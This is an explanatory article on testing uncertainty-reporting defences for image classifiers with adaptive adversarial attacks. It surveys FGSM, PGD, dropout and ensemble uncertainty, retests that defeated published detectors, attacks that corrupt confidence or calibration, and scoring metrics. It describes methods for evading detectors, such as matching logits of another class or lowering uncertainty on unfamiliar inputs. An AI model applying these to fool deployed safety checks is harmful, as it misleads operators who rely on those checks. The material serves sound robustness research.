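# Testing defences that report uncertainty with adaptive adversarial attacks

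## Defences that report uncertainty, and what a failed attack shows

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made small changes so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier mislabels it, often with high confidence. Researchers have proposed many defences, including a family in which the classifier reports an uncertainty score with each label and withholds the label when the score is too high. They hope that altered inputs will get high scores. The useful way to test such a defence is with an adaptive attack, which someone designs for that particular defence using knowledge of how it works.

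### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An attacker starts with an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and looks for a change $\delta$ that makes a classifier $f$ mislabel $x+\delta$. The size of $\delta$, measured in a stated norm, must stay within a limit $\epsilon$, called the perturbation radius. The usual norm for images is $\ell_\infty$, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, a common radius is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 on its scale from 0 to 255. An untargeted attack succeeds if $f$ gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label.

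Real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm bound. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used guide to such tests, concedes this but argues that a classifier that fails within so small a region will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. It also recommends white-box access by default, meaning that the attacker knows the model, its weights and how the defence works. This follows the principle in cryptography that a sound system stays secure even when everyone knows the algorithm. A defence may still draw fresh random numbers each time it runs, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

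Finding the worst permitted change is a maximisation problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $L$ is a loss that grows as the classifier does worse, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. For a deep network nobody can solve this exactly in reasonable time, so attacks approximate it. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once and moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

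$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

Even this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a network's confidence does not protect against such attacks.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$. After each one it moves the result back inside the permitted region, an operation written $\Pi$:

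$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

PGD usually starts from a random point in the region, and the attacker may restart it several times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated, higher maxima. They tested ordinary networks with no uncertainty score, so their result does not establish whether PGD is as dependable against a defence that averages many random predictions.

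### What the defences put out

An ordinary neural network has one set of weights and gives one list of class probabilities for each input. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior, which reflects how well the training data determine them. To classify an input, it draws many sets of weights from the posterior and averages the class probabilities they give. The network with any one of these sets of weights is called a member, and the averaged probabilities are called the predictive distribution.

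Nobody can compute the posterior of a neural network exactly, and the methods differ in how they approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method, draws samples whose distribution approaches the exact posterior as the run gets longer, but it is practical only up to a few hundred thousand weights (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024, *Attacking Bayes*). Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and samples from that. Monte Carlo dropout takes even less compute. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during use, so each pass applies a different random mask, and each mask counts as one member of the ensemble.

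Other defences also report uncertainty but compute it differently. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, each trained from a different random start. A Gaussian process uses a distribution over functions rather than weights. It keeps the functions that fit the training data, and their predictions vary more for inputs further from that data. An evidential network is a single network that outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. Small parameters mean little evidence and therefore high uncertainty. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a probability, and a large set indicates high uncertainty. It uses held-out data to size the sets so that they contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This guarantee assumes that new inputs are statistically similar to the held-out ones,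 and an attacker can violate that assumption.

### Two kinds of uncertainty and the rule for refusing

The usual measure of how unsure a predictive distribution is, its total uncertainty, is its entropy: zero when all the probability sits on one label and highest when every label is equally likely. With $M$ members, where $p_i$ is the prediction of member $i$ and $\bar p$ the average, the total splits into two parts:

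$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Expected data uncertainty is the average entropy of the members taken one at a time. It is high when the input itself is ambiguous, such as a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7. The mutual information $I$ is whatever remains, and it comes from disagreement between the members. It measures epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more training data could remove. Two members and two classes are enough to see the difference (entropies in bits):

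| Member A | Member B | Average | Total | Expected data uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

Two undecided ensemble members produce the same average prediction as two confident members that contradict each other, so total uncertainty is the same in both cases. Mutual information is higher when the members contradict each other, but it is zero whenever they give the same probabilities, including when they agree on a wrong label.

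The defence turns its score into a decision by selective prediction. Given an uncertainty score $s(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$, it answers when $s(x)\le\tau$ and rejects the input otherwise. Feng and colleagues use total uncertainty as the score, and other defences use mutual information or the variance of the members' probabilities. A lower threshold catches more suspicious inputs and also turns away more harmless ones. An attacker who wants the system to act on a wrong label now has two conditions to meet, a wrong label and a score below $\tau$. (Some attackers may care only about the score, for instance to make the system reject good inputs.)

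### Why uncertainty looked promising

Natural images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrangements. Many researchers supposed that adversarial changes push an image off this thin region, called the data manifold, into places where the network has no training data and has to extrapolate. If so, the members of an ensemble should disagree there, because they need not extrapolate in the same way, and mutual information should rise.

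Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, found a weakness in this reasoning. They plotted the mutual information of a dropout network across a two-dimensional map of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. It was mostly low near the data and high elsewhere, as hoped, but there were holes, which are regions far from any training image where the network was still confident. For example, the network classified a shapeless blot as a 2 with high confidence. Smith and Gal attributed the holes to dropout sampling weight settings around only one peak of the posterior. Combining a few dropout networks with different starting weights closed some of the holes.

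Smith and Gal also point out a more basic difficulty. An ordinary attack raises the probability of a wrong label, and that alone lowers the entropy of the prediction. Since mutual information cannot exceed total uncertainty, an attacker who makes the averaged prediction confident enough lowers both. Smith and Gal tested both measures on photographs of cats and dogs, using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Against an iterated form of FGSM, the total uncertainty of the dropout network had an AUC of 0.07, meaning that the altered images nearly always looked *more* certain than the harmless ones. Mutual information did better, at 0.73, and Smith and Gal took this as support for using it. Feng and colleagues later re-examined the detection claim and rejected it.

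The ranking of uncertainty scores also depends on the attack. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) reports that epistemic measures were worse than total uncertainty at detecting FGSM images, but better than all other measures at detecting PGD images. Neither attack was designed to keep uncertainty low, so good detection rates against them are little evidence that the scores would detect an attack that was.

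### What follows when an attack fails

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack. Its worst-case value is a minimum over every permitted change:

$$R(\epsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 only if the classifier is right at every point of the permitted region, but an attack tries only a few of those points. If one of them fools the classifier, the bracket is 0 for that input. If none does, an untried point still might. The accuracy measured under any attack is therefore an upper bound on $R(\epsilon)$, and a weak attack gives a high, uninformative bound.

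Combining several attacks can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images and another on 30, with 15 images in common. Then 55 images have a known adversarial version, so robust accuracy is at most 45%, compared with a bound of 60% from the better attack alone. A lower bound needs a mathematical proof, and the proofs available for neural networks cover only much smaller perturbation radii than the usual tests.

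Testing with attacks is unlike ordinary testing, where accuracy on held-out images is an unbiased estimate and more images make it more precise, because more images can't make up for a weak attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the *obscurity* of a model to a given attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack achieves. This gap can be very large. In the paper's retests, the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, fell from 75% to below 10% on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of a denoising defence for larger photographs fell from 75% to 0%. For adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, the retests established only that the true accuracy was below the original 47%. All three defences had survived earlier attacks, so survival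 alone could not show which of them was sound.

Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks also fail very often because of correctable mistakes in how someone applies them, and that these mistakes are hard to notice because a failed attack looks just like a good defence. The step size may be wrong, the run too short, or the loss badly matched to the goal. The defence may also mask its gradients, leaving the attacker without a useful direction even though adversarial inputs exist. (One theory is that Bayesian averaging makes the gradients cancel, but this needs separate checks.) Even a strong ready-made suite does not remove the problem, because attacks tuned on earlier defences may work poorly, or not at all, on a new one. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still measures robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with preset settings.

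### Dropout uncertainty in 2017: claim and retest

The first full cycle of claim and refutation for an uncertainty defence took about two months. In March 2017 Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed to detect adversarial images with Monte Carlo dropout. They ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the predictions varied:

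$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|p_i\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i\Big\|^2$$

This gives 0.32 for the contradicting pair in the table above and 0 for either agreeing pair. Smith and Gal later showed that the variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information, so the two scores are closely related. Feinman and colleagues combined the variance with an estimate of how densely training images of the predicted class surround the input in the network's internal representation. A simple classifier using both scores reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10 over all the attacks they tried.

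In hindsight, one row of their results showed that an attack designed without knowledge of the defence could defeat the dropout uncertainty score by continuing after the label changed. They ran two versions of an iterated FGSM on CIFAR-10. The version that stopped as soon as the label changed raised the uncertainty of 83.4% of the images. The version that ran for a fixed number of steps, which moved the images far into the wrong class, raised the uncertainty of only 4.0%. The density score caught these images, so the combined detector still did well.

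In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner retested ten detectors, including this one, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Their attack searches for the nearest adversarial image, rather than one within a fixed radius, by minimising the squared distance from the original plus a constant $c$ times a loss. The distance it needs measures the defence's robustness. When the attack was run without any knowledge of the detector, dropout uncertainty flagged 75% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

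Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack also failed. They treated "detected" as an extra class, combined the classifier and detector into a single function, and attacked that, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Had they stopped there, they might have reported the defence as partly successful. But they traced the failure to their own loss. The uncertainty score depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of $c$ could balance the score against the distance. They then removed the score from the loss. They fixed several dropout masks, defined a loss on the logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities) of each resulting network, and minimised the sum of these losses. If every network gives the same wrong label, the variance is small, so there is no need to minimise it directly. This attack succeeded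 98% of the time.

The successful attack had to change the images more. On MNIST, the average distance from the original image rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to what a person can see. On CIFAR-10 it grew fivefold, though the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken". That seems fair. Randomness had made the attacker's work harder, but the detection rates in the original tests were high mostly because the attacks were weak.

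### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

Researchers largely adopted the obvious remedy, which was to require adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose inventors had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then retested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences with their own attacks. All thirteen were much less robust than claimed, and most added no robustness at all. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

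Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they tested, but this doesn't show how often defences fail in general, because they chose cases that illustrated different ideas. They also say that some of those ideas may have merit in another form. However, they chose the defences before they knew the results, and the developers of twelve of them acknowledged that the attacks worked.

The case closest to an uncertainty defence is *The Odds are Odd*, a detector that adds random noise to an input and rejects the input if the logits shift too much. Its inventors claimed that it detected 71.4% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They had even tested it with expectation over transformation (EOT), the standard way to attack a randomised defence, which averages the attack's gradient over many random draws of the noise. Tramèr and colleagues saw that this test was too weak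 because PGD pushes the wrong label's score abnormally high, which the detector picks up. Attacks that look for the smallest change have the opposite problem, because they stop so close to the boundary between classes that noise pushes the image back across it. Tramèr's team instead took a normal image of another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. The detector caught only 17% of the resulting images, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. When they combined this new objective with EOT, it caught none.

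## Fix the attacker's goal, access and the score

An ordinary classifier fails under attack only by giving a wrong label. A classifier that can refuse to answer can also fail by refusing inputs it should have answered, or by answering inputs that belong to none of its classes. An attack that causes one of these failures may not cause another, so a tester has to decide what the attacker wants and knows before writing any attack code. The tester also needs a score that gets worse when the attacker succeeds, which several common scores don't always do.

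### What the attacker may want

As before, $f$ gives the label, $s$ is the uncertainty score and the system answers when $s\le\tau$.

| The attacker wants | Condition for success | What the test examines |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer, given confidently | $f(x+\delta)\ne y$ and $s(x+\delta)\le\tau$ | Whether the score flags errors that someone caused on purpose |
| A right answer, refused | $f(x)=y$ and $s(x)\le\tau$, but $s(x+\delta)>\tau$ | Whether the system stays usable |
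| An input from outside the training classes, accepted as familiar | $x$ has no correct label, and $s(x+\delta)\le\tau$ | Whether the system still notices that an input is new |
| A different confidence under the same label | $f(x+\delta)=f(x)$, and $s$ moves the way the attacker chose | Whether people and programs can rely on the confidence |

Defending against one of these goals can make the other easier to achieve. Lowering $\tau$ makes confident errors harder to produce, but it makes refusals easier because harmless inputs start closer to the threshold. At the extreme, a system that rejects everything unusual is safe from confident errors, but anyone can make it reject harmless inputs by adding a little noise. Anyone claiming that a defence is "robust" therefore needs to specify the attacker's goal.

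An attack that changes the confidence but not the label matters wherever someone acts on the confidence. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who uses uncertainty to decide which computer-drawn tumour outlines to check by hand. An attacker could raise the uncertainty everywhere, which creates a lot of needless work even if every outline is still correct, or lower it everywhere, which removes the warnings from the bad outlines.

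### Attacks on confidence that keep the label

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduces an attack called ACE that makes a network more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. ACE computes the gradient of the network's confidence in its answer and takes a single step of size $\epsilon$, which lowers the confidence if the answer is correct and raises it if the answer is wrong. If the step would change the label, ACE halves $\epsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times. Accuracy stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

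They measured the damage with a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. For a useful system, risk falls as coverage falls, because the system first declines to answer the inputs it is most likely to get wrong. The area under the curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, so a lower AURC is better.

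Galil and El-Yaniv ran ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the labels the victim network outputs and computes gradients on ten other networks. For a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the AURC rose from 7.0% to 14.2% at a radius of 0.0005 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) and to 43.7% at 0.005, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. The larger radius is about 1.3 of the 255 brightness levels, and the smaller is about an eighth of one level. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would remove nearly all of the smaller change, so the 14.2% result holds only for an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers to the network.

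The ten substitute networks were ResNet-50s like the victim, which made it an easy target. EfficientNet-B0, a different architecture, went from 6.9% to 18.5% at a radius of 0.005. The attack was much stronger with full access. At the same radius, almost all of the most confident fifth of EfficientNet's answers were wrong, although 78% of all its answers were right.

The defences that average several predictions fared little better in the black-box tests. At 0.005, the AURC of an ensemble of five ResNet-50s rose from 6.4% to 27.9% when the attacker's networks had the same architecture. The AURC of a dropout network rose from 9.5% to 21.3%. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a classifier with a separate output trained to decide whether to answer. On CIFAR-10, one version's error rate on the inputs it answered rose from 0.67% to 7.72% when they attacked that output directly, and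 to 8.29% when they attacked the ordinary class probabilities. Attacking the output that makes the decision therefore isn't necessarily the most effective approach. ACE takes only one step and Galil and El-Yaniv did not tune its settings, so all these figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do.

Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge a practical weakness in ACE. The attacker has to know whether each answer is right to decide whether to raise or lower the model's confidence in it, which requires the true labels or a model good enough to stand in for them.

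Ledda and colleagues avoided this requirement by testing only overconfidence attacks, which lower the reported uncertainty. They also described underconfidence attacks, which raise it, but did not test them. Their most effective attack moves every member's prediction towards the label the average already favours, so accuracy does not fall. They used ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 with either dropout or an ensemble of five networks. Each attack ran for 150 PGD steps at radii from 1/255 to 8/255, with 30 random predictions per step for the dropout networks.

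At 8/255, the variance between ensemble members fell to around $10^{-6}$, compared with around $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout. Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles are the least robust of the methods they tried. Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles resisted ACE better than single networks, and that larger ensembles resisted it better still. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because the first compares ensembles with dropout under a long attack and the second compares them with a single network under a one-step attack. The lower variance also doesn't, by itself, show that ensembles are easier to attack. If the threshold is well above $10^{-4}$, the system accepts both inputs and the attacker gains nothing from the lower variance.

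A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) describes four attacks on calibration. The underconfidence attack lowers the classifier's confidence on every input, and the overconfidence attack raises it. The "maximum miscalibration" attack, the only one that needs the true labels, lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, as ACE does. The fourth attack moves the confidence on each input to a randomly chosen level. All four discard any change that alters the predicted label.

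The table gives their black-box results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The classifier's accuracy was 88.1% in every row.

| Attack | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 91.6% |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 46.5% |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 99.6% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 50.2% |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 51.4% |

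The underconfidence attack needed a median of about 43 queries per image. In a separate comparison, for images that started near 90% confidence, lowering confidence by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, while raising it by ten points took 36.5. Part of that gap comes from the ceiling at 100%, since starting from 80%, the averages were 6.5 and 9.8. Even so, lowering a system's confidence seems to take few queries, which is a reason to test for forced refusals as well as confident errors. But these results do not show how many refusals an attacker could force, because calibration error does not depend on a refusal threshold.

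Detectors designed to spot ordinary attacks also did worse against attacks that leave the predicted label unchanged. On CIFAR-100, SpectralDefense had an AUC of 1.00 against the ordinary version of the black-box attack. Its AUC was 0.71 against the underconfidence version and 0.52, close to guessing, against the overconfidence version. It dropped much less against the white-box overconfidence attack, to 0.94.

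### Inputs from outside the training classes

Researchers often recommend Bayesian networks for detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. Feng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could prevent this detection. They mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, for instance handwritten digits and pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST benchmark. They altered only the unfamiliar images, using a PGD attack to lower the network's total uncertainty about them. The attacker needs no true label here, because any class the network predicts for these images is wrong.

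Most of the networks were then less uncertain about the altered clothing images than about real digits, so a system that rejected the most uncertain half of its inputs would have rejected nearly all the digits and classified the clothing. The networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better, but still worse than random rejection.

Ledda and colleagues found the same reversal in a mixture of 600 CIFAR-10 images and 900 CIFAR-100 images, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, both dropout and ensembles rejected most of the unfamiliar images first. As the attack radius grew, they gradually began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. Ledda and colleagues also attacked DUQ, a network that measures uncertainty by the distance between an input's internal representation and the centre of the nearest class. Small changes to the images quickly made its uncertainty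 estimates less reliable, but at larger radii its accuracy after rejection did not fall to zero. They think some unfamiliar images may have started too far from every centre for the attack to bring them close.

These results are a problem for a system that relies on uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs, but they do not measure confident errors on familiar ones. An attacker who starts from an unfamiliar input only has to lower the uncertainty, because the label is already wrong, while one who starts from a correctly classified digit also has to change the label.

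### What the attacker knows

"White-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to describe an attacker's access to an uncertainty defence. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attacker sees only labels, while the one in Obadinma and colleagues' tests also sees how confident the classifier is. A tester should state separately whether the attacker has each of the following:

- **The weights.** With them the attacker can compute exact gradients. Otherwise the attacker has to estimate gradients from queries or borrow them from other networks.
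- **The posterior samples.** Feng and colleagues let the attacker draw samples from the posterior, and used 10 at each attack step and 100 to score the result. If the defence keeps a fixed set of weight samples, the attacker may know exactly which networks will vote. If it draws new dropout masks each time, the attacker can know only how it draws them.
- **The uncertainty score.** An attacker who lowers total uncertainty may or may not get past a defence that checks the variance of the predictions.
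- **The rejection threshold.** An attacker who knows $\tau$ can stop lowering the uncertainty once the score is below it and spend the remaining steps on the label. Otherwise the only safe plan is to push the score as low as possible.
- **The true labels.** These are easy to get for someone who photographs a stop sign and alters the picture, and hard to get for someone who intercepts a stream of other people's medical scans.

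True labels need care even when the attacker has them, because an attack that uses the true label in its loss can leave traces of that label in the altered pixels. This problem is called label leakage. A simple attack may leave much the same pattern on every image of a class, and a network that has learnt the pattern can use it to recover the right answer. ACE instead leaks whether the network was right, because that determines whether the attack pushes the network's confidence up or down.

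The usual precaution is to use the label that the defence predicts for the unaltered input, as Feng and colleagues do in their attack on uncertainty defences. This changes the attack only when the prediction is wrong. The attack then pushes the input away from the wrong label and may well push it into the correct class, which corrects the error and raises robust accuracy.

This may explain why the accuracy of Feng and colleagues' networks under PGD is close to their error rate on clean images. Their dropout network on CIFAR-10, for example, kept an accuracy of 4.2% under attack and misclassified 5.9% of the clean images. The explanation is a guess, because they do not state which labels this attack used and say only that they did not try to drive the accuracy to zero. In any case, the remedy is to count every input that the defence gets wrong before the attack as a failure, whatever happens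 to it afterwards.

### Robust accuracy with a right to refuse

For an attacker who wants confident errors, the most direct score is robust accuracy with rejection at a fixed threshold. An input counts in the defence's favour if the system answers the clean version correctly and then either answers correctly or refuses at every point within the radius:

$$R_\tau(\epsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y,\ s(x)\le\tau\}\cdot\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{or}\ s(x+\delta)>\tau\}\Big]$$

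Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls one minus this quantity the robust risk with detection. A real attack gives only an upper bound on the quantity itself, as with ordinary robust accuracy.

A rejection counts as a success on an attacked input and as an error on a clean one. Without the penalty on clean inputs, a system that rejected everything would score 100%. Leaving rejected clean inputs out of the calculation also inflates the score, though less visibly. If a defence rejects 40 of 100 clean inputs and withstands the attack on 54 of the other 60, its robust accuracy with rejection is 54%, but dividing by the 60 inputs it answered would give 90%.

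The tester should choose the threshold $\tau$ on clean held-out inputs, for instance so that the system rejects 5% of them, and then keep it fixed. A threshold chosen after looking at the attacked inputs is fitted to one attack, and a real attacker may use a different one.

The score depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants refusals, every refusal must count as a failure, so the condition inside the minimum becomes $f(x+\delta)=y$ and $s(x+\delta)\le\tau$. For inputs from outside the training classes, the natural score is the share that the system accepts after the attack, at the same threshold.

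### Why a very good detector should cause suspicion

Tramèr proved that detecting and refusing adversarial inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly, at least if computing time does not matter. From any detector that is robust at radius $\epsilon$, one can build a classifier that never refuses and is at least as robust at radius $\epsilon/2$. Many researchers have treated detection as the easier problem.

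Suppose an attacker has moved a clean input $x$ to $\hat x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away, and the detector handles $x$ correctly in the sense of the formula above. The new classifier first runs the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector gives a label, the classifier repeats it, and that label is right because the detector never gives a wrong label within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches the region within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for any point that the detector accepts, and gives that point's label. Such a point always exists, because $x$ itself lies in the region and the detector accepts it. The point the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from $x$, so its label is also right.

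Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The proof also depends on counting rejected clean inputs as errors, because the search might otherwise find nothing.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector for radius $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a point within $\epsilon/2$ that the classifier labels differently. The detector also rejects some harmless inputs, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

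For a deep network, finding an accepted point in the region is an intractable optimisation problem, so nobody can use the construction to make a practical classifier. The theorem also doesn't rule out a fast and robust detector, even though the classifier built from it would be too slow to use.

Tramèr still takes the result seriously, partly for empirical reasons. The construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence so far suggests that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. Nobody knows how to use unlimited computation to build a much more robust classifier. If data is the main limit, a detector that implies such a classifier is as surprising as the classifier itself. Someone who thinks more computation could produce one has less reason to be surprised.

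Readers can use this to check a published claim quickly, by halving the radius and asking whether the same robust accuracy would be believable for an ordinary classifier. In Tramèr's example, a defence that may refuse inputs is claimed to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best known result without extra training data was about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors he checked, 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. None of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough, and later retests broke many of the detectors.

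Papers that do not state robust accuracy with rejection often report enough numbers to bound it. If a defence mislabels 5% of clean inputs, rejects another 5%, and accepts a wrong label on 10% of attacked inputs, it fails on at most 20% of inputs. This implies a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 80% at half the attack radius.

Defences with mathematically proven robustness offer some support for the equivalence. One certified detector for CIFAR-10 had a provable error within 3% of what Tramèr's construction gives when it starts from the best certified classifier. However, the equivalence does not hold for every system. Gluch and Goldwasser have shown that for some generative tasks, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than correcting the outputs, a result discussed in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024). The check therefore applies to classifiers, where the set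 of possible answers is small.

### Scores that average over thresholds

Many papers report a number that summarises performance across all possible thresholds instead of fixing a single threshold. This avoids an arbitrary choice but can hide how the defence performs at the threshold someone would use in practice.

The AUC from the previous section, often written AUROC, depends only on how attacked and clean inputs rank by uncertainty, not on their class labels, so an attacked input that the system still classifies correctly with low uncertainty counts against the detector even though it does no harm. Feng and colleagues use average selective accuracy (ASA), which does take account of class labels. They reject the most uncertain inputs first, at every rate from 0% to 99% in steps of one percentage point, and average the accuracy on the remaining inputs. On the same data, ASA is essentially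 one minus the AURC.

An invented example shows how badly these scores can mislead. Two defences each classify 100 clean inputs correctly and the 100 attacked versions wrongly, and each uses a threshold that rejects 5% of the clean inputs. Defence A gives 80 of the attacked inputs higher uncertainty than any clean input, and the other 20 lower uncertainty than any clean input. Defence B gives all 100 attacked inputs lower uncertainty than its 20 most uncertain clean inputs, but higher uncertainty than the other 80.

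| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average selective accuracy | 57.6% | 77.2% |
| Attacked inputs rejected at the fixed threshold | 80% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy with rejection | 75–80% | 0% |

Defence B is useless at its threshold, yet its AUROC equals that of Defence A and its average selective accuracy is much higher. The averages give it credit for thresholds at which the system would reject a fifth of all harmless inputs or more. (Defence A's robust accuracy is a range because it depends on whether the five rejected clean inputs are ones whose attacked versions slipped through.)

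Real results show milder forms of the problem. When Galil and El-Yaniv attacked VGG16, another image classifier, the AURC was 20.8% at a radius of 0.005 and 29.8% at 0.05. The larger radius gave the worse AURC, but the smaller one did more damage when the system answered more than 60% of its inputs. Only the full risk-coverage curve shows this.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can even improve under attack. Obadinma and colleagues tried their overconfidence attack on a vision transformer that classifies images of German traffic signs. Its accuracy was 94.7%, but its average confidence was only 92.2%. The attack raised average confidence to 97.6%, and ECE fell from 0.040 to 0.029, even though the attack was designed to raise confidence on wrong answers as well as right ones. ECE counts underconfidence on right answers much like overconfidence on wrong ones, so it can miss the second failure,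 which matters most, when a classifier is accurate but underconfident.

The scores also differ in how they treat a clean input that the system rejects:

| Score | A rejected clean input |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy with rejection | Counts as an error |
| AUROC | Counts only through its rank among the attacked inputs |
| Risk-coverage curve, ASA | Drops out of the error rate and lowers coverage |
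| ECE | Does not arise, as there is no rejection |

For a defence meant for deployment, the main result should be robust accuracy with rejection at a fixed threshold, reported alongside the share of clean inputs rejected. The full risk-coverage curve is also useful because readers can look up the threshold they care about. A single average cannot replace the fixed-threshold result or the curve.

### The true limits of average selective accuracy

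To interpret an average selective accuracy, readers need to know its highest and lowest possible values. For a test set in which half the inputs are clean and correctly classified, and half are attacked and always misclassified, Feng and colleagues give a maximum of 87.5% and a minimum of 12.5%. These figures assume that accuracy changes linearly as the rejection rate rises from 0% to 50%, but the change is nonlinear because accuracy is divided by the number of remaining inputs, which shrinks as more are rejected. The corrected figures below are this reference's own calculations.

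A perfect detector rejects attacked inputs first. After it has rejected a share $r$ of all inputs, the clean half makes up $0.5/(1-r)$ of the remainder. A completely fooled detector rejects clean inputs first, so correct answers make up only $(0.5-r)/(1-r)$ of the remainder. Both formulas hold up to $r=0.5$. Beyond that, accuracy on the remaining inputs is 100% with the perfect detector and 0% with the fooled one.

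| Rejection rate | Best, straight line | Best, true | Worst, straight line | Worst, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
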